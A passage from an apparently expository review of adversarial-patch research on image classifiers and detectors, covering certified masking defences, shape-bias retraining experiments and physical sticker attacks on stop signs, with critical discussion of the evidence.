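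A cap gives a guarantee only if the patch can reach few positions, so *DetectorGuard* (2021) combines capping with a BagNet's small windows. The guarantee is also weak when two labels have similar scores, which is common when there are 1,000 labels. If every position in the example gave 3.5 for "speed limit" instead of 1, three positions at the cap of 10 would be enough to change the label.

Researchers compare these defences by *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a defence labels correctly and for which it can prove that no patch of a given size, anywhere in the image, would change the label. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for ImageNet with one square patch covering 2% of the image. Without a defence, the ResNet and the ViT in its comparison labelled 82.3% and 84.8% of clean images correctly.

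| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Capped evidence, BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| Masked evidence, BagNet | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| Double masking, ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| Double masking, ViT | 83.9% | 62.1% |

*PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced double masking, which works with any classifier because it hides parts of the picture itself. Its square masks are placed so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever the patch is. The classifier labels the image once under each mask. If all the labels agree, the defence returns that label. If they disagree, the defence takes each image that received a minority label, keeps its first mask, and adds every mask in turn as a second. If a minority label stays the same under every second mask, the defence returns it. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

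This works if the classifier would label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. When a patch is present, the mask that hides it gives the right answer, and no second mask can change that answer. A wrong minority answer will change when one of the second masks hides the patch.

Lyu and colleagues report a higher certified accuracy, 75.5%, for a ViT with only one round of masks. That figure is doubtful. Their masks cover each possible patch six times, and when the answers disagree, the defence returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if no label does. An attacker could let the right label appear a seventh time, and the defence would then return the wrong majority label.

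Traffic signs are harder to protect than ImageNet photographs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested double masking on German road signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained networks, double masking certified between 1.7% and 4.8% of the signs. A mask big enough to hide the patch can also hide the symbol in the middle of the sign, and the speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits.

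When Saxena and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on signs covered by pairs of masks, its certified accuracy under the double-masking defence rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, while its accuracy on clean signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. They also tested adversarial patches, which lowered the accuracy of a normally trained, undefended ResNet-50 from 99.2% to 76.6%. Adding double masking without the new training lowered it slightly further, to 74.6%, but with both, accuracy was 85.7%. The patches were digital and were not designed to overcome the defence, so only the certified figure holds against a better attacker.

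The defence is also slow. Saxena and colleagues needed 666 runs of the classifier per image to check every combination of 36 masks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *MRCert* that certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set with double masking takes 38 to 40 hours on one graphics card, or nearly three seconds per image.

Another limitation is that researchers calculate certified accuracy on clean images whose labels they know, whereas a car's computer has to classify images without information about whether they contain a patch. Zhou and colleagues proved that earlier masking defences can restore the right label on an attacked image but can't certify that label. Their defence, which uses up to four masks at once, can do both. But for a 2% patch it certified 39.5% of clean ImageNet images, while PatchCURE, a faster successor to double masking, certified 53.4%.

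Detecting a patch is easier than recovering the correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified accuracy only 0.5 to 5.8 percentage points below clean accuracy on ImageNet, road signs and a third dataset. Certification there guarantees that a patch can't change the label without triggering a warning. A driver could act on the warning, but a self-driving car would still have to identify the sign.

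Nearly all of these guarantees assume a single square patch, but Eykholt and colleagues put several stickers on their stop sign. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE could not certify any image against two patches 48 pixels wide, each about the size of the plain sticker considered earlier. Certified defences therefore do not yet cover the multi-sticker attack on stop signs.

### Patches and vision transformers

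Attention in a transformer could give a patch even more influence than it would have in a model that averages local evidence. Softmax makes each tile's attention weights add up to one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 195 tiles have a matching score of 0 and the tile under the patch has a score of 8. The patch then receives e^8 / (e^8 + 195), or about 94% of the weight. Every tile with attention weights like these would take in mostly the patch's content, so capping the evidence in the last layer would come too late to help.

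This shows what attention allows, but it doesn't show that real patches work this way. Zhou and colleagues measured the model's labels but did not examine its attention weights. They used 500 ImageNet photographs to attack a vision transformer adapted for masking defences. With a patch 16 pixels wide, the area of one tile and 0.5% of the image, the undefended transformer labelled 14.6% of the photographs correctly. With a patch 32 pixels wide, it labelled none correctly.

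The number of labels also matters here. On photographs from only ten ImageNet classes, the transformer still labelled 54.6% correctly with the smaller patch, though again none with the larger one. This makes it unsafe to compare the transformer with the ResNet-50 that Saxena and colleagues attacked, which still got 76.6% of its answers right on 43 kinds of sign under a different attack.

Transformers handle missing parts of a picture better than ResNets, which is why double masking certifies more images with a ViT. But a blank square is easier to handle than one designed to mislead. The 2026 results show that a newer architecture has not removed this weakness, but they come from classifiers with fixed lists of labels, so they don't establish how vulnerable current vision-language models are to patches.

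### What a person does with the same patch

Someone who sees a bright sticker beside a banana will probably look at the sticker but still call the banana a banana. This is the usual reason for saying that patches fool machines and not people. It is very plausible, but it was an assumption in the patch experiments described here, in which nobody recorded where people looked or asked them to name the main object with and without the patch.

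Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, did show patches to people, but asked them to guess how a machine had labelled each picture. They used 22 of the images by Karmon and colleagues, such as a subway train that the network labelled "milk can". About 200 people chose between the network's label and one from a different picture in the set, both illustrated with photographs. Eighty-seven percent of participants picked the network's label more often than chance, and participants as a group did so for all 22 images.

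People can therefore find some resemblance between a patch and its target when they are given choices. This fits the observation that many patches look like small versions of the target, and Zhou and Firestone suspect that the toaster sticker would give a similar result. But "subway train" was never one of the options, so the experiment doesn't show whether the patch weakened anyone's impression of the train. Zhou and Firestone compare such images to a cloud that looks like a dog. A person can notice the likeness without believing that the cloud is a dog, whereas a classifier has to choose one label and can't express the difference.

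This rule of one label per picture explains part of the contrast with people, who can say "a banana and a sticker". A detector can also label objects separately, and Brown and colleagues expected that a toaster patch would make it report a toaster without affecting the rest of the scene. But *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) suggests that a well-designed sign on the pavement could stop a car's vision system from detecting pedestrians, other cars and street signs, even without touching them. Separate labels are therefore not enough to protect the other objects if a patch can still influence how the network processes its surroundings.

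If an opaque sticker hides the digits on a speed limit sign, a driver can't read them either, and no defence could recover them from that image alone. The failure peculiar to machines is the one in the worked example, where the evidence for the right answer is still visible but a few positions outweigh it. Brown and colleagues produced that failure with a colourful patch, optimising every pixel. An attacker can vary much less with a few plain black and white stickers, and we can't determine from the arithmetic alone whether they could add enough false evidence to cause the same failure.

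## Retraining experiments: whether more human-like cues make a network harder to fool

If classifiers are easy to fool because they use the wrong cues, training them to use more human-like cues should make them harder to fool. Researchers have tried this in several ways and tested the retrained networks on faint attacks, on patches and on *corruptions*, meaning noise, blur, fog and other damage that no attacker designed.

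### Why a correlation is not enough

Networks with a higher shape bias tend to be more robust. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 networks on 106 benchmarks and attacked each with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Shape-bias scores from cue-conflict images correlated strongly with robustness. But a network's average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack, and its average similarity to human behaviour at most 7%.

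That correlation doesn't necessarily mean that using shape makes a network robust. Adversarial training raises both robustness and the cue-conflict score, so a few adversarially trained networks among the 118 could produce the correlation by themselves. The attacks were also very weak, changing each pixel by at most one brightness step, because Hoak and colleagues wanted to reveal differences in robustness between the networks rather than defeat them all.

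To show that a network's use of a cue affects its robustness, an experimenter has to change the cue, confirm that the network now uses it differently, and then find that robustness has changed too. Even this result can mislead, because new training images change more than one thing about a network. A good check is to change the same cue by another method and see whether robustness changes again.

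### Stylised training images

In the best-known intervention, Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of 79,434 paintings. Training on the repainted images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The repainting removed local cues. A BagNet limited to patches 9 pixels wide had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs, but one trained on the repainted images managed this for only 10% of them.

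The network trained only on repainted images was more accurate than an ordinary one under nearly every distortion in the main tests, including several kinds of noise and changes in contrast, but not under blur. On ordinary photographs, its accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. Training on both kinds of image raised this to 74.6% and lowered the error score on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 corruptions, from the ordinary network's 76.7 to 69.3. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improved robustness to the networks' greater use of shape.

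Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, applied the check described above. They raised shape bias in a second way, by training on edge drawings, which keep an object's contours and remove its texture. They used ResNet-18 networks and 20 ImageNet classes, and trained every network except the ordinary one first on altered images alone, then on a mixture of these and photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs.

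| Altered training images | Shape answers, of 100 conflict images | Texture answers, of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge drawings, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

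Training on edge drawings quadrupled the number of shape answers but made the network slightly worse on corrupted images. The most robust network gave fewer shape answers than any other retrained one. All four networks trained with style transfer scored above 71% on corrupted images, compared with below 65% for the two trained without it. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that style transfer helps because it adds variety to the training images, and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. Borrowing styles from other photographs worked nearly as well as borrowing them from paintings.

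A higher shape bias is not enough for robustness, even if another kind of shape cue would have helped. A network trained on edge drawings may depend on thin, sharp lines, which noise and blur damage badly.

An experiment by Mummadi and colleagues suggests that ordinary training already produces robust features but gives them little weight. They took a network trained on photographs, froze its filters, and retuned only the normalisation layers, which rescale each feature map. Tuning these layers on blurred images raised accuracy on blurred images from 43.0% to 77.3%. Tuning them on stylised images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. This would not be a fair test of a defence, because the network was tuned on the same corruption it was tested on.

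A stronger preference for shape can also reduce accuracy on some tasks. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, with a version whose filter weights were spaced further apart, a change that earlier work had linked to shape bias. With only the last layer retrained for each task, the altered network scored 1.1 percentage points higher on traffic signs and 26.5 points lower on dog breeds. Favouring shape therefore helped only slightly on signs, where symbols and outlines carry most of the information. Sawada and colleagues did not test the networks against attacks.

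### Adversarial training

Adversarial training doesn't aim at any particular cue. It looks for weights θ that keep the loss L low even after the worst permitted change to each image:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with no pixel changed by more than ε

Each step of adversarial training runs an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) against the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked images correctly.

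Adversarial training is the most dependable way to make a network resist attacks that alter an image only faintly, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, that accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points, and the protection was still far from complete.

The usual explanation for the loss of accuracy on clean images is that adversarial training stops a network from using fragile signals, including some that help it classify those images. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tried to recover some of that accuracy by leaving the most important pixels of each training image unaltered, so that the network could still learn fragile signals there. They report higher clean accuracy with robustness maintained or improved. When they asked people to spot altered images, people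 nearly always missed the smallest changes but fairly often noticed changes of about five brightness steps, which is less than the eight that most CIFAR-10 tests allow.

Adversarial training also changes which cue a network appears to follow. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that this training turned texture-biased networks into shape-biased ones but did not improve their performance on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. If a preference for shape itself protected networks from corruptions, these networks should have improved.

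It is doubtful that adversarially trained networks use shape any better than standard networks do. Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the preference for shape on cue-conflict images more than methods designed to do so, but their own benchmark showed no better use of either shape or texture. Texture may be the more fragile cue, so a network that learns to ignore fragile signals gives fewer texture answers. If so, robustness raises the shape-bias score, whereas the usual explanation is that shape bias makes networks robust.

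### A visual diet modelled on infancy

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless world. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether starting with poor vision helps a network. They used published measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 to schedule changes to the training images, reducing blur and increasing colour as the simulated child grew up. To imitate the development of contrast sensitivity, they split each image into striped patterns of different frequencies and deleted every pattern weaker than a threshold, which they lowered with age. In the version they tested most, one pass through the training images represented two months of life. All tests used ordinary sharp images.

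An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. A mild version of the diet raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the strongest version reached a shape bias of 0.90, within the human range. Shape bias was lower when Lu and colleagues shuffled the order of the developmental stages.

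Surprisingly, the diet's contrast threshold alone raised shape bias to 0.73, while blur alone raised it only to 0.41. The threshold deletes a photograph's weaker patterns. This removes much of the surface detail but keeps the layout, because the strongest patterns mostly correspond to large structures.

The diet also improved performance on a harder test of shape, in which elements of a scene, such as buildings or clouds, form the outline of a cat or a teapot. The strongest version, trained on ImageNet, named the hidden shape in 36.2% of images, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on stylised images. A high score on cue-conflict images therefore doesn't guarantee that a network can recognise a shape made of separate parts.

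At the highest severity of image corruption, the balanced version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on images with defects such as heavy compression.

The attack results are weaker than they look. Under the strongest PGD attack in Lu and colleagues' tests, diet training raised accuracy from 11% to 39%. But that attack could change each pixel by only 0.001 of the brightness range, about a quarter of one brightness step and a sixteenth of the common ImageNet limit of 4/255. Saving the attacked picture as an ordinary image file would round such a change away. The paper's "black-box attacks" are random noise, so they belong with the corruptions. Adversarially trained networks did well against the white-box attacks, but they did worse than the diet-trained network on this noise and took 4.6 times as long to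 train.

The experiment also does not show that shape was responsible for the gains. Stronger versions of the diet generally produced both more shape bias and more robustness, but the diet also trains a network to do without faint patterns, which could help against noise whether or not the network uses shape. Nobody has yet separated the effect of shape bias from the diet's other effects, as Mummadi and colleagues did for stylisation.

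### Brain-aligned networks and the human frequency band

Shao and colleagues separate cause from correlation most clearly. They started with networks from an earlier project, which had chosen seven regions along the brain's object-recognition pathway. For each region, the project had trained a network to classify photographs while making its last internal layer respond to images as that region did in humans. Networks matched to later regions resisted faint attacks better. Networks matched to random signals, or to brain responses for the wrong images, gained less robustness. Matching real brain activity therefore seems to cause some robustness, but this leaves open what the networks learn from it.

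Spatial frequency was a plausible candidate. Shao and colleagues attacked each network and measured how much of the successful changes' energy fell into each octave. An attack that can change an image only by a limited amount should concentrate its changes at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive, so this gives a profile of the frequencies the network relies on. They then compared the profiles with robustness across the seven brain-aligned networks and three controls, using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and −1 when they are reversed.

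| Band, cycles per image | Correlation between reliance and robustness (ρ) |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The more a network relied on the spatial-frequency band that people need to recognise objects, the harder it was to fool, with a correlation of 0.98. This suggests that using more human-like cues may make networks more robust.

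Shao and colleagues then trained new ResNet-18s to rely on chosen bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they left the striped patterns in the chosen band in place and randomly shifted all the others. Shifting the patterns destroys the structure they carry without changing their strength. New profiles confirmed that the networks relied more on the intended band.

Steering towards the human channel made the networks less robust, and stronger steering reduced robustness further. Steering towards low frequencies left robustness unchanged or raised it slightly. Steering towards both produced a profile much like that of the brain-aligned networks, and again made the networks easier to fool than ordinary ones.

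The sizes of the effects also count against frequency as the main cause, because larger shifts towards low frequencies did not produce larger gains in robustness. In a matched comparison, two networks steered towards low frequencies shifted about two and four times as far as the brain-aligned networks had. One was no more robust than any brain-aligned network, and the other only equalled a brain-aligned network that had barely shifted towards low frequencies.

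Scrambling the human channel during training reduced robustness, but scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image reduced it more, so the human channel was not especially necessary either.

The networks were small, with 50 categories, and altering training images may be a poor imitation of the brain, where individual neurons are tuned to different frequencies. A filter built into the network might act differently. But the finding agrees with two other results. In the masking experiments, adversarial training made networks more robust but also widened their channels. And when Huang and colleagues trained a network on low frequencies alone, a standard attack defeated it almost completely. Shao and colleagues suggest that robustness comes from keeping each category compact and well separated from the others in the network's internal representation, and that the frequency profile is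 a side effect.

### Patches

The reported tests of stylised training, the developmental diet and frequency steering did not include patches, the kind of attack that matters for the stop sign. Adversarial training has been tested against patches, and the protection it gives against faint changes mostly does not carry over to them.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, simulated the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues on 40 photographs of stop signs. Most adversarially trained networks did at best slightly better than the original network. The best one, trained on attacks that grew stronger over time, still labelled fewer than half of the signs correctly under the stronger sticker attacks. In a second test, the attacker tried to defeat face recognition by recolouring the frames of a pair of glasses, which covered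 6.5% of the image. The accuracy of the best adversarially trained networks fell below 40%, and the training had also lowered their accuracy on unaltered faces by about 20 percentage points.

The training had made the same networks much more robust to the faint attacks it used, but those were the wrong attacks to train against.

Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, found a partial benefit from adversarial training. They designed ten patches, each covering 5% of the image, to fool three older networks, then tested them on 127 networks, including those three. Adversarially trained networks lost about as much accuracy as ordinary ones but almost never gave the label the attacker wanted, perhaps because patches designed for ordinary networks contain signals that adversarially trained networks ignore. This is weak evidence of protection, because an attacker could well do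 better by designing the patch for an adversarially trained network.

Training on small rectangles placed by an attacker did help. Wu and colleagues trained networks on images in which the attacker had chosen both the rectangle's position and its contents. They report high robustness to the stop-sign stickers, the glasses and adversarial patches, although the training used none of these. The variety of rectangles seems to matter. In a face-recognition experiment, *Adversarial Sticker* (2021) reports that training on one fixed sticker protected a network against that sticker but changed a different sticker's success rate by about 3% at most.

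The table shows what each intervention did in these experiments.

| Training | Faint attacks | Corruptions | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised images | Not tested | Fewer errors | Not tested |
| Adversarial training | Far fewer errors | No overall gain | Little protection, though fewer targeted errors |
| Developmental diet | Fewer errors, extremely weak attacks only | Far fewer errors | Not tested |
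| Matching brain activity | Fewer errors | Not tested | Not tested |
| Steering to the human channel | More errors | Not tested | Not tested |
| Steering to low frequencies | Same or slightly fewer errors | Not tested | Not tested |
| Adversarial rectangles | Not tested | Not tested | Far fewer errors |

The stop-sign result helps test whether reliance on texture explains why stickers fool networks. Adversarial training removes much of a network's dependence on faint, fragile patterns but leaves it vulnerable to stickers, while training on rectangles protects against stickers without discouraging the use of texture elsewhere in the image. This suggests two separate weaknesses, a sensitivity to faint signals and a tendency to let one small region decide the label. The evidence is not conclusive, because Wu and colleagues did not measure which cues their networks used. They also pasted the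 stickers onto photographs by computer, so the attacker controlled every pixel exactly, which is impossible with a printed sticker on a real sign.

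## Stickers on stop signs: the physical experiments

Printing, daylight, the camera lens and image resizing can all alter how a real sticker appears in an image, and the distance to the camera changes from frame to frame. Eykholt and colleagues designed their attack to work despite these changes.

### Each term answers an obstacle

The attack looks for the alteration δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), y*) ]

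Here f is the classifier, y* is the label the attacker wants, and J is the loss for that label. A small J means the classifier assigns a high probability to "Speed Limit 45". The rest of the formula deals with the physical world.

The average, E, accounts for changes in distance and angle. A pattern tuned to a single photograph may fail on the next one, just as some of the patches by Karmon and colleagues failed when moved by one pixel. So the attack averages the loss over many photographs x_i of the sign, taken from different positions, and over digitally cropped, brightened or distorted copies. The function T_i transforms the alteration to match each photograph, so if the sign appears rotated, the sticker rotates with it. The same δ has to work on all these images, which probably discourages very fine patterns.

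The mask M, like the one in the patch formula, confines the change to chosen areas of the sign. It also lets the attacker shape the change to look like ordinary vandalism.

The non-printability score (NPS) rises when a sticker contains colours the printer cannot reproduce, so the search avoids them. For each colour in the sticker, the score multiplies the distances between that colour and every colour the printer can produce. If the colour is printable, one of those distances is zero, and so is the product.

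The remaining term, weighted by λ, keeps the alteration small.

### The results

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two sign classifiers they had trained themselves. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers and a final layer that scores each kind of sign. They trained it on about 4,000 photographs of 17 common American signs, and it labelled 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN is a larger network, trained on a German collection of 43 kinds of sign with American stop signs in place of the German ones. It labelled 95.7% of its test images correctly.

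In the stationary tests, the camera photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to one side. In the drive-by tests, a phone in a car filmed the sign from about 250 feet until the car had passed it, at up to 20 mph, and the classifier labelled every tenth frame. The researchers counted a success only if the classifier gave the altered sign the attacker's chosen label and the clean sign the correct label under the same conditions. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), a longer early version of the study, gives the counts behind the percentages.

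| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign, like a faded sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 frames (100%) |
| Rectangles, like abstract art | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 frames (84.8%) |
| Graffiti reading "LOVE" and "HATE" | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | Not reported |
| Rectangles, like abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 frames (87.5%) |

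The drive-by failures occurred mostly within about 5 feet of the sign, where a car could no longer stop in time.

The rectangles covered the parts of the sign that the classifier was most sensitive to. The researchers suspect the graffiti did worse because its letters partly missed those areas. If so, a sticker's position matters as well as its content.

For LISA-CNN, the search produced solid black and white rectangles, although any printable pattern was allowed. Plain stickers can therefore add enough false evidence to change a label, which the arithmetic for patches could not show. The averaging and the printing penalty both favour simple designs, so this result doesn't show that a fine pattern would have failed on a digital image.

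Some of the results were close, which a success rate doesn't show. The table below gives the two most probable labels at five of the 15 positions.

| Position | Rectangles, LISA-CNN | Graffiti, LISA-CNN | Rectangles, GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 feet, straight on | Speed Limit 45 (0.64), Lane Ends (0.11) | Stop (0.40), Speed Limit 45 (0.27) | Speed Limit 80 (0.88), Speed Limit 70 (0.07) |
| 5 feet, 45° | Speed Limit 45 (0.37), Stop (0.31) | Yield (0.21), Stop (0.20) | Keep Right (0.82), Speed Limit 80 (0.12) |
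| 10 feet, straight on | Speed Limit 45 (0.77), Lane Ends (0.04) | Speed Limit 45 (0.48), Stop (0.23) | Speed Limit 80 (0.98), Speed Limit 100 (0.006) |
| 10 feet, 15° | Speed Limit 45 (0.71), Stop (0.08) | Speed Limit 45 (0.58), Stop (0.21) | Stop (0.75), Speed Limit 80 (0.20) |
| 40 feet, straight on | Speed Limit 45 (0.68), Stop (0.14) | Speed Limit 45 (0.54), Stop (0.21) | Speed Limit 80 (0.99), Speed Limit 100 (0.002) |

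The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so these probabilities can be converted into logit differences. LISA-CNN gave the clean sign's correct label an average probability of 0.968. At that probability, the logit for "stop" leads every other by at least ln(0.968/0.032), or 3.4. With the rectangles in place, "Speed Limit 45" led "stop" by 1.6 at 40 feet but by only 0.2 at 5 feet and 45 degrees. The stickers had therefore shifted the difference by at least 5.0 in the first case and at least 3.6 in the second, which was barely enough to put "Speed Limit 45" ahead.

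Even a high-confidence error could disappear when the viewing angle changed. From 10 feet straight on, GTSRB-CNN gave "Speed Limit 80" a probability of 0.98. When the camera moved 15 degrees to the side, the network classified the same sign as "stop" with a probability of 0.75.

Another test bears on whether the network used the sign's outline. Eykholt and colleagues covered a right-turn warning sign, a yellow diamond, with a poster that altered only the arrow. LISA-CNN labelled it "stop" from 11 of the 15 positions, although its outline and background colour were nothing like a stop sign's, and gave it another wrong label from the other four. The top label's probability was low, between 0.13 and 0.52, so the poster seems to have removed evidence for "right turn" without adding much for "stop".

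### Limits of the experiment

The attackers knew the weights of both classifiers, which an attacker on the street would not. Both classifiers were also small, and LISA-CNN had learned "Speed Limit 45" from only 114 photographs. But a single sticker also made Inception v3, a full-sized ImageNet classifier, label a microwave "phone" from nine of ten positions.

The hand-cropping was another limit. When the researchers tried looser, partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the rectangles made LISA-CNN give the chosen label 70% of the time and any wrong label 90% of the time. For GTSRB-CNN, the figures were 60% and 100%. Careful cropping therefore helped the attacker get a particular label, but the classifiers still misread the sign in most cases without it.

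The drive-by figures come from a few dozen frames of one sign, which a team member held up in a mostly empty parking lot. Consecutive frames resemble one another, so 28 successes in 33 frames is much weaker evidence than 28 successes on 33 different signs. The tests did not systematically vary the lighting, and the car never went faster than 20 mph.

Another objection is that nobody needs such an attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) calls the stickers "far from subtle" and points out that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. This is a good argument about priorities in road safety, but it doesn't make the experiment less informative about vision, because a bag hides the sign from both drivers and cameras, while the stickers leave it readable to drivers only.

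### Would a detector be fooled?

The most serious objection was that cars don't receive neatly cropped signs. It began with an experiment on an older kind of attack. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues altered photographs of stop signs across the whole image, printed them on A4 paper, photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran the detector YOLO on the new photographs.

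From 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean prints and 29% of those altered by the researchers' strongest attack at that distance. From 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect, apparently because its fine pattern blurred. Patterns that the researchers had designed to fool a sign classifier were coarser, and one kind worked better from farther away. Detection of those prints, relative to clean ones, fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 23% at 1.5 metres.

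YOLO missed most of the clean prints at the longer distance, so that comparison is rough. But the researchers also fixed larger prints, still smaller than a real sign, to a stop sign and drove towards them. The detector rarely got an altered print wrong. They concluded that a car could take a majority vote over many frames and ignore the occasional error.

The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues were a better test, because the attack had averaged over distance from the start. An error in 84.8% of frames would win a majority vote. In October 2017, the same critics ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published images and videos. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reports that both found the stickered signs about as well as clean ones, and it offers several reasons:

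- Cropping a sign tightly and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and slant, so the classifier had an easier range of views than a detector has.
- The classifier saw only 32 by 32 pixels, nearly all of them sign. Each prediction in YOLO draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, so an attacker may have to change more of them.
- A detector's boxes rarely fit an object exactly, so the sticker appears at a slightly different place in each box.
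- A detector also sees the surroundings, which may help it to recognise the sign.

These reasons explain why one set of stickers failed on detectors that its makers had not targeted. They did not rule out that other stickers could succeed, as the critics acknowledged. Within months, three of the critics fooled both detectors, though with large alterations, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017).

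*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) then adapted the sticker attack to YOLO. YOLO v2 divides the picture into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in total. The attack minimised the highest probability of "stop sign" in any of these boxes. Once that probability falls below the detector's threshold, YOLO detects no stop sign. The attack also moved and rotated the sign at random during the search, and it penalised differences between neighbouring pixels to produce smoother patterns, which worked from farther away.

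The researchers filmed the signs from up to 30 feet away. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the stop sign. The researchers designed the alterations to fool YOLO, so the Faster R-CNN figures measure how well the alterations transfer to another detector.

| Alteration | YOLO, indoors | YOLO, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
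| Poster over the whole sign | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two rectangular stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Detectors can therefore miss a stickered sign, but the effect depends heavily on the conditions. In the outdoor test, a majority vote across video frames would have missed the stickered sign with YOLO but detected it with Faster R-CNN. The paper gives no miss rate for a clean sign in the same videos, so the stickers may not have caused some of these misses.

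Other groups also overcame the objection in 2018. *ShapeShifter* fooled Faster R-CNN with obvious alterations. *Rogue Signs* tested a system that finds signs by their shape and then passes them to a CNN for labelling. As a car with a camera behind its windscreen approached printed signs at about 10 mph, the CNN gave the attacker's label to 95.74% of the frames in which the system had detected an altered traffic sign. In such a system, a correct outline gets the sign to the CNN, but the CNN can still mislabel it.

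These experiments all tested research models. Commercial systems add further steps, such as keeping a detected sign in memory between frames, so they need to be tested separately.

### Plain rectangles and patterned edges

In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) used plain black or white rectangles instead of an optimised pattern. They pasted one or two rectangles onto Street View pictures of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign. They tried sizes from 5% to 50% of the sign's width and height, searching for a single position that worked on all three signs.

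One black rectangle made LISA-CNN label all three signs "pedestrian crossing", with a probability of 0.87 for the stop sign. One white rectangle made the network label the stop sign "Speed Limit 25", with a probability of only 0.38, and failed on the yield sign.

Etim and Szefer's evidence is weak because they used three images and one small network, edited the images digitally, and chose each sticker's position using the same three images on which they reported success. The best black sticker measured 40% by 50% of the sign, big enough to hide much of the lettering from a person too. But the stickers changed the network's label even though they had no texture.

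The wrong labels hint at how the stickers work. With black stickers, LISA-CNN labelled three very different signs "pedestrian crossing". It seems more likely that the network defaulted to this label once the stickers hid the real evidence than that it detected features of a crossing sign. White stickers may work differently. American speed limit signs are white with black digits, so the network could treat a white rectangle on a red sign as crude evidence of a speed limit sign. The black and white stickers used by Eykholt and colleagues may have benefited from the same resemblance, though nobody has tested this.

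Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, altered only a thin ring along the sign's edge, covering less than 10% of the image on average. They attacked four networks trained on 58 kinds of Chinese road sign and counted any wrong label as a success. At its best, the attack changed the labels of 80% to 92% of the digital images, depending on the network.

They printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. The network they had designed the ring for misclassified 78.3% of the photographs, and three other networks misclassified 43% to 52%. These figures are probably higher than a random selection would give, because the prints came from the images that had transferred best. The distances were also short, since 1.5 metres from a sign filling the width of the page would correspond to about 5.5 metres from a full-sized stop sign.

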